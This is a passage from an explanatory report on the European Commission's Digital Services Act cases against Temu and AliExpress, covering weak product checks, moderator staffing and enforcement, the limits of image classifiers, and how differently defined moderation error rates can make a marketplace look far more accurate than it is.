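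Temu welcomed the approval and said its risk assessment method had improved considerably since 2024. It has until late February 2027 to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to November 30, 2026. The choice of metrics will matter a great deal, but *Kommission akzeptiert Temus DSA-Aktionsplan* points out that the Commission's announcement doesn't name them.

A separate part of the European Commission's investigation concerns Temu's measures against illegal goods. On November 17, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's product checks and penalties were ineffective and its content moderation weak (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Temu rejected this, saying that its measures reduce the risk effectively and that it expected an amicable resolution (Infobae, *Bruselas acusó a Temu de no frenar la venta de productos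 ilegales*, 2026). The company can examine the file and reply before any final decision, which could bring a further fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Temu appeared to check mainly the information in a listing and compliance with its own terms, not the safety of the product. Temu also compared listings with ones it had already found non-compliant, but didn't focus enough on unsafe goods. The number of moderators hadn't grown in line with the number of listings. Temu penalised individual stores, so a trader who lost one could keep selling through others.

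### Classifiers, staffing and enforcement

A better image classifier would fix only some of these problems.

| Finding | What failed | Would a better image classifier help? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal products circulated undetected on AliExpress | Detection | Only if the violation shows in a photo |
| AliExpress left detected products online for weeks | Action after detection | No |
| Sellers kept trading after penalties on both sites | Enforcement | No |
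| Sellers avoided AliExpress's checks by miscategorising goods | Checks before publication, staffing | Possibly, by comparing the photo with the category |
| Temu's comparison with known violations neglected unsafe goods | Choice of what to look for | Possibly, for products that look alike |
| Temu had too few additional moderators as listings grew | Staffing | Partly, if it reduced wrongful flags |

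The public documents contain little about image models. Courthouse News reported that the Commission's preliminary findings against AliExpress in June 2025 described automated systems that sellers could easily trick. But the final announcement explains only one way to evade product checks, which is to list an item in the wrong category. It doesn't mention altered photos or give a classifier's error rate.

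In one of its 2025 commitments, AliExpress agreed to limit the visibility of adult products, for example by using AI to scan and blur their images automatically. This is a different task from finding banned goods, and the commitment doesn't specify how accurate the software must be.

The products in these cases also limit what the findings can show about classifiers. An unsafe charger can look identical to a safe one, so a marketplace might detect assault rifles very well and still do very badly on a test of chargers. The two cases are much better evidence about staffing, enforcement and the use of weak metrics than about image classifiers.

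### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services, apart from most small companies, to publish a content moderation report at least once a year. Services that use automated tools must describe the tools, their precise purposes and any safeguards, and provide "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large platforms to report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. That breakdown suits text better than photos, and the law doesn't require separate results for weapons, ivory or altered images.

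Article 15 doesn't define accuracy or the rate of error, so different calculations can give very different results for the same system. In the first section's example, a marketplace with a high threshold screens 1 million listings, catches 700 of the 1,000 prohibited ones and wrongly flags about 500 permitted ones. In the next table, we assume that the marketplace removes every flagged listing, and that one in five sellers whose permitted listings are removed appeals and wins.

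| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all decisions | (300 + 500) / 1,000,000 | 0.08% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 100 / 1,200 | 8% |
| Removals that were wrong | 500 / 1,200 | 42% |
| Prohibited listings missed | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |

A marketplace could publish the 0.08% figure and appear almost perfect while missing nearly a third of prohibited listings. Standard reporting templates, which apply to data from July 2025 onward, should make reports easier to compare, but they can't show how many prohibited listings went undetected.

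eBay's 2026 report leaves this gap too. The company could fill much of it by publishing an estimate of prohibited live listings from a random sample, with the sample size and confidence interval. It could publish the share of wrongful removals from a second random sample alongside it, so that readers could see whether fewer misses had come at the expense of honest sellers.
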